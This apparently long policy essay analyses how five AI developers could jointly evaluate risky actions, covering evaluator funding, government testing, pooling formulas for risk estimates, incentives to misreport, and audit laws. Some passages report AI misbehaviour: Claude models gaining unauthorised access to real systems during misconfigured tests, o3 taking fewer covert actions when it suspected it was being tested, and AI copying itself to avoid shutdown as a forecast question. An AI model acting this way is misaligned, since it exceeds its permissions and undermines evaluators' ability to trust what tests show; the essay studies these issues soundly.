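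A developer that pays its own evaluator could also cut the funding over a bad result. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for embedded evaluation, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Under a joint procedure, all five developers could pay into a pooled fund at a fixed rate. If none could withdraw its share over a bad result, no single developer could punish the evaluator financially.

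### Government testing

Governments have an advantage as common testers because they can examine several companies' models without selling a competing one. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement set no pass mark and did not require a company to delay a release if the institute found a problem.

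The British body, now the AI Security Institute, has a similarly limited role. The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would not be a regulator and that its tests would not certify any system as safe.

Outside testers can start well before a launch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given testers early versions of o3 as well as the ones it was about to launch. The groups it said it had worked with included government institutes and several private evaluators. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it runs under its own safety policy.

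The companies also set the thresholds. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Governments could contribute, but each company would write its own definition. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. However, each company judges whether it has kept this promise and can revise its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. There may have been good reasons for the updates, but a joint procedure would require all five developers to agree to them.

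Rival companies have learned the results of government tests mainly from published reports. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and shared their findings with the company. They published a report in November, about four weeks after the release. It covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Other developers could learn from the report, but it came too late for them to use it to object to the release.

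In June 2026, a US executive order called for a broader, voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though the government has other ways to block a model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who decides what counts as a dangerous result, or whether other developers learn of such a result.

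Thirty days would be a clear improvement on the ten business days METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, but "up to" sets only a maximum, so a company could comply by offering much less.

A government that ran the same tests on all five developers' models could still be very useful to a joint procedure, because it could tell the other developers how a model compared with earlier ones without revealing how it was built. The model's developer would have to consent in advance, because a company that can withhold a bad result after seeing it will sometimes do so.

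### When the common test is wrong

A shared test settles some disagreements well. If one developer thinks a model can write working attack code and another doubts it, the evaluator can ask the model to write some. Disagreements remain about values, such as how much a faster route to new medicines is worth if it also helps attackers, and about what will happen after release. Any mistake in the test also affects all five developers, including those that would have caught it in their own testing.

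Suppose the five commission one test of how much a model's weights would help attackers. The evaluator tests the model as its developer would host it, still trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model refuses nearly everything, so the evaluator reports little danger. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so the test doesn't show how much the weights would help attackers.

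Publishing the weights still has a true value of −1. Suppose the flawed report raises every developer's estimate by 1.5, so the estimates now centre on +0.5. Suppose also that the developers trust this test as much as they would a good one, which halves the typical spread of their estimates to 0.5. Each developer then favours publishing 84% of the time.

| How often the harmful action gets through | No common test | Sound test | Flawed test |
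|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can act | 58% | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of five must approve | 3% | 0.01% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | Almost never | 42% |

Even if any of the five can veto the harmful action, it now goes through 42% of the time. The five may also feel more confident than before because they agree with each other. A test that was wrong in the other direction would similarly cause them to reject good actions. If it lowered every estimate of an action worth +1 by 1.5, a majority would approve that action only 3% of the time.

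One evaluation supplier's error can recur across several tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The harm came from the tests themselves rather than from misleading results.

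Anthropic's own first search for such cases also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. That search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic came across the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing to share records with an outsider therefore helped even before the outsider saw them, because it made the company look again.

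Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and it took fewer covert actions when it did. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

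This weakness is especially bad for a shared test, because neither repeating the test nor showing the results to more people corrects it. Evaluators need evidence from situations where a model has no reason to suspect a test, which is one reason to give them records of ordinary internal use.

The simplest additional precaution is to test a model that already has the dangerous ability, perhaps one that researchers have trained for the purpose. If the test rates that model as safe, the evaluator should throw out the results. Developers can also commission a second team that uses different methods. If each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But a second test produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, at least one will flag 19% of them. Two teams that use the same public test questions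 may miss the same things, in which case the second test adds much less.

Each developer should also write down its own estimate before it sees the shared result. Otherwise, if five developers agree, nobody can tell whether they reached the same judgement independently or all relied on the same report.

### Judging a testing scheme

An evaluator's access should match the action under review. An evaluator who advises on publishing a model's weights needs to be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards. For a model that stays inside the company, the evaluator needs to see monitoring records and talk freely with staff, and API access is close to useless.

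The testing period should be long enough for a competent team to find a problem, the developer to fix it, and the evaluator to test again. Ten business days may be enough to run five tasks on a finished model, but that seems unlikely to be enough to investigate whether a model is hiding something. The period should restart if the developer substantially changes the model after the test, since the result describes the earlier version.

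An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it, who can reject its staff and who can end the arrangement. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for its pilot, which helps independence, but OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on any request for more access. Companies have legitimate reasons to screen people who will see their secrets. In a joint procedure, the five developers could approve a list of evaluators together in advance, so that the company under test could not choose a lenient one.

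Publishing the findings informs the public, but the other developers need them before they decide. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to tell them its conclusion and what it could not examine. A ban on reporting results about internal-only models, like the one in Transluce's agreement, would make joint decisions about internal use impossible.

None of the arrangements described here lets the evaluator stop the developer, even when a model fails a test. Under a joint procedure, the members could agree beforehand that a failed test blocks the action until they have voted to allow it. The evaluator should decide whether the model has failed, because a developer and an informed outsider can read the same evidence differently, as METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold show. The members also need a rule for inconclusive tests. For an irreversible action, they should usually treat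 such a test as a failure.

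## Combining several developers' risk estimates

Five developers who have read the same test report will still estimate the risk differently. To decide together, they need a fixed rule for combining their estimates into one, which is called pooling. Pooling takes little effort compared with testing, and it stops the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone. However, the choice of formula can reverse the decision, and no formula corrects a mistake that all five share.

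### Collecting the estimates

The developers first have to agree on one precise question. If they ask only how dangerous a model is, each will answer a different question. The question should specify an event, a date and a condition. For example, if developer A publishes these weights, how likely is it that within two years somebody uses them in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people? The developers should also estimate the chance of a similar attack if A keeps the weights private, because only the difference between the two estimates counts against publishing.

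Each developer then writes down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. They exchange evidence and reasons, estimate again in private, and combine the second set of numbers. Researchers have collected expert judgements in roughly this way since the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts answer in repeated rounds and see anonymous feedback in between (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study with 272 experts.

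The IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a newer variant. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree, or even change their estimates, because the organisers combine the final numbers mathematically.

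*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish a survey would find. Eight groups with a total of 76 people took part, and 58 of those people stayed for the second round. The researchers later checked 13 of the questions against what happened. The groups' averages were more accurate than the typical individual in both rounds. After the second round, six of the eight groups beat three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time, and they contained it 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

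Some of the improvement came from catching simple errors. One participant had entered 60 starfish and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion; the true figure was 0.14. But the second round improved only about half of the group estimates that changed, and there was no control group, so participants might have done as well by thinking again on their own.

In the study, groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 combined, so estimates from five AI developers may be enough. Experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, which is a reason not to give extra weight to the company that sounds most expert.

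Researchers have already used the protocol to estimate AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest hacking exercise that a hypothetical model could solve and estimated the chance that a cybercrime group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder exercises gives a scale that converts test scores into risk estimates. Developers could agree on such a scale before anyone knew how each developer's model would score.

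Collecting expert risk estimates quickly becomes a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability for a single ransomware scenario. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, all with ranges and written reasons.

### Three formulas, two decisions

Call the estimates p₁ to pₙ. The three most common ways to combine them are these:

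- The average is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle estimate when they are in order.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p). The pooled odds are O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

Suppose the five developers put the chance that an action leads to catastrophe at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and they have agreed to stop if the pooled figure is above 3%. The average is 5.7%, so they would stop if they pooled by averaging. They would go ahead if they used the median, which is 2%, or the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about 0.005, 0.010, 0.020, 0.053 and 0.25, and the fifth root of their product is 0.0267, which is a probability of 2.6%.

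| Rule | Figure that decides | Result with a 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can act alone | 0.5% (the lowest) | Goes ahead |
| Median | 2% | Goes ahead |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | Goes ahead |
| Average | 5.7% | Stops |
| Any developer can veto | 20% (the highest) | Stops |

The best argument for averaging is that the pessimist may be right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when the estimates describe alternative possibilities and nobody knows which one holds. If each of the five developers is equally likely to be right about the danger, the pessimist's estimate adds 4 percentage points to the average, which is enough by itself to exceed the threshold. The group would still have to stop if it gave the pessimist only a 5% chance of being right and divided the rest equally among the other four.

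The drawback is that a single high estimate can decide the outcome, whether it comes from a real discovery, a blunder or a wish to delay a rival. The median protects against this, and it also does well on ordinary forecasting questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares the median with the average on an error score where lower is better. For superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, the median scored 0.111 and the average 0.112. For the general public the gap was wider, 0.145 against 0.159, perhaps because the public gives more extreme answers. But the median can also hide a real discovery. In the five-developer example, it would stay at 2% even if the pessimist found something the others missed and raised its estimate from 20% to 90%.

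The geometric mean of odds suits small probabilities because it reflects the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which hardly affects an ordinary average. It is equivalent to averaging the log odds. New evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds, so *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the method as averaging the experts' evidence. The method's weakness is that very low estimates have a lot of influence. If the most optimistic developer said 0.001% instead of 0.5%, the pooled figure would fall from 2.6% to 0.8%, while the ordinary average would barely move.

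A single estimate of exactly zero would make the pooled figure zero, however high the others were. This could happen, since some prominent researchers hold such views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe with Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

For irreversible actions, the average is probably the best default, because it takes account of a serious minority warning without giving every developer a veto. The developers should choose the formula before they see any estimates, since afterwards each could argue for the one that gives the answer it wants. They should also set the threshold with the formula in mind, because a 3% threshold is much stricter for an average than for a median when, as here, one estimate is far above the rest.

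### What averaging gains, and what shared mistakes take away

In the running example, a harmful action with a true value of −1 goes ahead 58% of the time if any of the five developers can act alone. Suppose they instead act only if the average of their estimates is above zero. Each estimate has a typical error of 1, but independent errors partly cancel, so the average is more reliable than any one estimate. If each error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

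variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With five developers and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance of the average is 0.2 and its typical error is 0.45. The action now goes ahead only if the average is wrong by more than twice its typical error, which happens 1.3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6, the typical error is 0.77, and the action goes ahead 9.8% of the time.

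| Correlation between errors | Harmful action goes ahead if anyone can act | Harmful action goes ahead if the average decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Pooling helps less as the correlation rises, because developers make more of the same mistakes and disagree less often. Adding more developers helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, five developers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and even an unlimited number would approve the harmful action 7.9% of the time. Nobody has measured the correlation for real AI developers, but their shared tests and research make a 9.8% chance of approval more realistic than 1.3%. A developer that tests in an unusual way may therefore add more to the pool than a better-informed one that uses the same methods as the others.

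Averaging also causes few false refusals. It blocks a good action worth +1 in 1.3% of cases when errors are independent, compared with 58% under a veto, and in 9.8% of cases when errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The median is somewhat worse than the average when all the errors are ordinary. If those errors are independent, developers using the median would approve the harmful action 3% of the time. The median is much better when one developer is badly wrong. If one of the five misread a test and overestimated the value by an extra 5 units, the developers would approve the harmful action half the time using the average, but only 12% of the time using the median.

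### Sharing evidence and sharing conclusions

Suppose all five developers initially think a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and after some testing all five say 5%. The average, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 5%. Whether 5% is the right combined estimate depends on how the developers reached their individual estimates.

If all five developers read the same report, 5% is right, because there is only one piece of evidence. But if each ran a different test and found a separate warning sign, the risk is much higher. Going from 1% to 5% means each test multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 5.2. If the tests are independent, together they multiply the odds by 5.2⁵, or roughly 3,800, and the probability should be about 97%. The developers reach the same five conclusions in both cases, so no formula that uses only the conclusions can distinguish the cases.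 The developers would immediately learn which case they were in if they compared their tests.

Forecasters have a partial remedy called extremizing, which moves a pooled estimate further from 50% to allow for evidence that only some people have. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when people hold different information, a small shift is more likely to help than to hurt. But extremizing can be dangerous for rare disasters. If the developers multiplied the logarithm of the odds by 1.5, a pooled estimate of 5% would fall to about 1.2%, even in the case where the right answer is 97%. The estimate should instead move away from what people believed before they saw the evidence, which for a catastrophe is usually far below 50%.

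In theory, sharing conclusions could be enough. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and all know each other's final estimates and rationality. But they doubt that the theorem applies to practical disputes, partly because people start from different beliefs.

Developers that keep their evidence from rivals could still share their initial risk estimates, how much the evidence changed those estimates, and what kind of test produced it. This would be enough to spot most double counting and to notice when several different tests shift the estimates in the same direction.

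### The 2022 tournament and its successors

Sharing evidence doesn't always bring people's estimates closer together. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about 170 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were mostly specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and members of the combined groups argued again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn cash for persuading others.

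The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster saw chances of 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

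The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, participants complained that they argued in written threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. But a 2023 follow-up study added video calls and got much the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

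The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from broader outlooks, such as whether the world usually changes slowly and how far to trust an argument with many steps.

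If two developers disagreed this much, the outcome would again depend on which formula they used to pool their estimates. The average of 0.12% and 20% is 10%, which is above a 3% threshold, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which is below it.

A joint procedure also can't yet rely on short-term track records to decide whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe should count for more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions from 2022 that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Over all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate,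 and accuracy had no clear relation to views on long-term risk. Pooling still helped, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did no better than extrapolating recent trends.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, suggests that some of the disagreement comes from not specifying how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Two developers could therefore agree on how dangerous any given level of AI is and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different rates of progress.

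Experts and superforecasters were also fairly close on smaller harms. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62% and 70% respectively. This is mildly encouraging for joint decisions, because developers can estimate the concrete harms of one action without estimating the fate of humanity this century.

### What developers publish, and what pooling would need

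As of December 2026, developers do not appear to publish risk estimates that could sensibly be combined. One reader could take the "low" risk in Anthropic's August report to mean 2% and another 0.01%. Company leaders sometimes give numbers, but for different events and dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It contrasts this with its expert panel's 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, but averaging the two figures would not produce a meaningful estimate.

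To be comparable, developers' estimates would have to cover the same event and period, and make the same assumptions about safeguards and other developers' actions. They should also use the same units. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament report noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. Specialists would probably be less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested that.

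The developers could also agree on a risk model that breaks the path to disaster into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving each expert the full risk model and asking for an estimate of every part, with written reasons. Two developers might then find that they agree on what an AI model can do and disagree only on how many attackers would use it. They could settle that with evidence, whereas they might never resolve an argument about a single overall percentage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and against it. The group should know this because a developer that has tested a model for months and one that is guessing may both say 2%.

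None of this has to be public. Developers could give their estimates to an evaluator they all accept, which would check that they had answered the same question and then apply the formula.

AI systems could provide a further estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) pools weekly risk forecasts from several frontier models. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on less common kinds. One of these is the conditional question, such as what will happen if a developer publishes its weights. Companies taking part in the decision may also have built the forecasting models, and models with similar training may share blind spots. It would be sensible to show the developers an AI forecast after they make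 their first private estimates, and to leave it out of the pool until AI forecasters have a track record on conditional questions.

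## Keeping developers' risk reports honest

Every formula for pooling estimates assumes that the developers report what they believe. But all five have a stake in the decision, and some will gain by reporting something else.

A developer about to publish a model's weights gains by understating the risk, since a refusal would block the launch. A developer that has fallen behind gains by overstating the risk of a rival's model, because a delay gives it time to catch up. A developer can also mislead the others by withholding test results, which it has a reason to do if they would reveal how it trained its model. The other four then estimate the risk without those results.

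Understating risk is the most dangerous of these, because a model's owner usually knows the most about it and nobody can undo an irreversible action that was wrongly approved. The understatement can be unintentional, since managers who have promised a launch date may find it easy to doubt a bad test result.

### How far one false report can move the result

Suppose again that the honest estimates are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and that the group stops if the average is above 3%. The developer that owns the model gives the 20% estimate, based on internal tests nobody else has seen. If it reports 0% instead, the average falls from 5.7% to 1.7% and the project goes ahead. A smaller lie would also work, since reporting 6% would lower the average to 2.9%.

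| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.7%, stops | 2%, goes ahead |
| The developer at 20% reports 0 | 1.7%, goes ahead | 1%, goes ahead |
| The developer at 20% reports 100% | 21.7%, stops | 2%, goes ahead |
| The developer at 0.5% reports 20% | 9.6%, stops | 5%, stops |

Overstating the risk is even more effective. If five developers' reports are averaged and the threshold is 3%, a single report above 15% stops the project even if the other four are zero. Averaging therefore gives a veto to any developer willing to lie, even though it seemed a good default partly because it does not give every developer a veto.

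The median protects against developers who exaggerate in the direction they already lean. The developer whose estimate is 20% can report 100%, and the median stays at 2%. If each developer wanted only a group figure close to its own honest estimate, none could gain by lying, because a developer can move the median only by reporting a figure on the other side of it, which moves the median further from that developer's estimate.

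But developers care about the decision rather than the figure. A developer that believes the risk is 0.5% may still want to delay a rival. If it reports 20% instead, the median rises from 2% to 5% and the project stops. The median limits the damage, because a single liar can push it only as far as the next honest estimate. If the developer at 5% had reported 2.5%, the lie would not have stopped the project.

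The group could also leave out the owner's estimate, but no formula can recover information that its holder withholds. The other four estimates average 2.1% and don't reflect the owner's warning, so the project would still go ahead.

### What unverified reports can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of reports that nobody can check. A sender knows something, such as how risky a model is, and sends a message to a receiver, who acts on it. The sender faces no direct penalty for lying and wants a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

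Owners cannot credibly report exact risk levels under these conditions. Suppose a model's risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The group wants its precautions to match the risk, and the owner wants them 0.1 lower. If the group took reports at face value, an owner whose model was at 0.6 would report 0.5. The group would learn to add 0.1, the owner would then subtract more, and soon the group could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

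Owners can still report honestly when they choose between broad categories instead of giving an exact number. If owners want the group to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is, honest reporting is possible with at most two categories, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The group treats these as 0.35 and 0.85, the middle of each range. An owner whose risk is 0.75 wants the group to act as if it were 0.65. That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the owner reports the higher category, though it would have understated an exact number slightly.

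The message can distinguish fewer categories as the two sides' interests move further apart. If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal outcome, a gap of 0.01 allows up to seven categories and a gap of 0.05 allows up to three. At 0.25 or more, the message conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

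A developer with a launch at stake probably has very different interests from its rivals. Without checking, rivals may therefore be unable to believe much more than a vague label, such as the "low" risk in Anthropic's August report. Asking for a percentage instead would make the report look more precise without making it more informative. To get more information from the developer, the group has to penalize lying or make the report verifiable.

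### Paying for accuracy

One way to make lying costly is to score each forecast against what later happens. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, defines a proper scoring rule as one under which an expert expects the best score by reporting its true belief. A common example is the quadratic or Brier rule. Let *x* be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. A developer that reports *r* pays a penalty of (*r* − *x*)². If it really believes the probability is *p*, it expects to pay

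(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*. The rule works well for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, but badly for AI catastrophes.

The penalties would have to be enormous, because understating a small probability changes the score only slightly. Suppose a penalty of 1 equals $1 billion. If the developer that believes the risk is 20% reports 6%, its expected penalty rises by 0.14² × $1 billion, or about $20 million. If publishing is worth $100 million to the developer, it will lie. To make honesty more profitable, a penalty of 1 would have to exceed $5 billion, or $40 billion for a developer that believed the risk was 5% and considered reporting zero.

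A catastrophe may also leave nobody to collect or pay the penalty. If developers pay only when no catastrophe occurs, the expected penalty becomes (1 − *p*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* is zero. Even a developer with nothing to gain from the launch would then have an incentive to report no risk.

Another problem arises when the forecast decides whether anyone acts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) notes that the usual analysis assumes forecasters have no influence over whether the outcome becomes known, but here they do. If a developer that is behind reports a 100% risk, its rival's project is stopped. Nobody then finds out whether the project was safe, so the developer is never penalized for exaggerating.

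Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where people bet on the results of each option and the bets determine which option is chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organiser always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts. The known fix is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being picked. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the organiser must then sometimes pick an option forecast to be worse. That might be tolerable for an advertising campaign, but a group deciding whether to publish model weights would occasionally have to publish a set it believed to be dangerous.

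*Proxy Forecasting* suggests scoring people on their forecasts of something the organiser will observe whatever it decides. The five developers could forecast whether, within a month, an evaluator will manage to retrain the model to help with an attack. The evaluator would run the test even if the group refused the release, and every developer would soon have a track record. This seems worth doing, but a developer could forecast the test honestly and still lie about how many attackers would use the model.

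None of these rules removes the developer's stake in the decision. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall if rain is likely and in the park if it is not. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier proposes a compensation rule that pays experts enough to cancel their interest in the decision. The payer must know the size of that interest, although modest errors lead to only limited misreporting. For AI developers, the group would have to pay an owner roughly what a refused launch would have earned, and every owner would claim a very high figure.

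### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction rewards each developer according to how well its report fits the others' reports, so the rewards don't have to wait for the outcome. The idea is that developers who have looked at the same danger should tend to report similar things, so one that saw a warning sign should expect others to have seen one too.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Each developer runs its own test, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A developer earns a reward if its report matches that of another developer picked at random. If its test flags the model, there is a 57% chance that the other developer's test did too. If its test finds nothing, there is an 86% chance that the other test also found nothing. Either way, the developer does best to report truthfully as long as the others do.

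However, honest developers would match only 79% of the time, whereas they would match every time if they all agreed to report "safe" whatever they found. More elaborate versions pay extra for agreement on unusual answers, which makes this strategy less attractive, but five companies that deal with each other regularly are well placed to collude. Peer prediction also discourages developers from reporting the dangers that the group most needs to know about. A developer that finds a danger with an unusual test knows that its rivals probably missed it, and so expects to lose money by reporting it. The reward also has to outweigh the value of a launch, as under a scoring rule.

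### Sealed reports and raw evidence

An easier safeguard is to seal the private first estimates that pooling already requires and send them to the evaluator. This makes it harder for an owner to tailor a lie to the other estimates. The owner in the example could get away with reporting 6% only because the other four estimates added up to 8.5%. Without knowing that total, it would have to guess how low to go. Sealing doesn't stop an owner from reporting zero, but it leaves a dated record that an investigator can later compare with the company's internal documents.

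Asking developers for evidence as well as numbers would help more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a separate line of research, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, on settings where people can withhold information but cannot fake it. In such settings, a developer with a good test result will show it, so the others take silence as a bad sign. Developers with middling results then show theirs too, to avoid looking worse than they are, until only those with the worst results stay silent.

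Trade secrets make it harder to infer danger from a missing result, because they give developers a legitimate reason to withhold it. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and their developers always withhold the results, while 30% of the developers of safe models withhold theirs to protect trade secrets. A model with withheld results then has only a 27% chance of being dangerous. This is another reason for developers to show the common evaluator their unredacted results and a complete list of the tests they ran. Without the list, they could run ten tests and submit only the best three results.

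Evidence is also the best protection against a rival that exaggerates the risk. A developer rarely has private knowledge of someone else's model, so if it reports a risk above 15%, which is enough on its own to block the project, the group could require it to name a test that the evaluator could run. If the test found nothing, the developer would have to lower its estimate or the group would leave it out of the average. This would sometimes exclude a sound worry that no available test could confirm, but without some such rule the average is too easy to abuse.

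### Audits

An auditor can check whether the evidence is genuine and complete. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer only has to publish a high-level summary.

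California is moving more slowly. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state will set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and will bar anyone not on it from conducting audits the laws cover. OpenAI supported the two bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards.

A yearly audit would be a poor check on any single risk report, because it mainly establishes whether a developer followed its own safety framework and may come months after the release. A joint procedure needs somebody to inspect the evidence before the vote. Later audits still help, since a developer that knows an outsider will read the full file next year has to keep its account consistent.

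### What California and New York punish

Two state laws forbid AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their own models or about how they manage that risk. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act copies much of it (amended text, New York State Senate). Both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon.

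Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) also may not make false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The fines apply only to large developers.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From January 1, 2027 |
| Bans false statements about the developer's own models | Yes | Yes |
| Bans false statements about a rival's models | No | No |
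| Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes | Yes |
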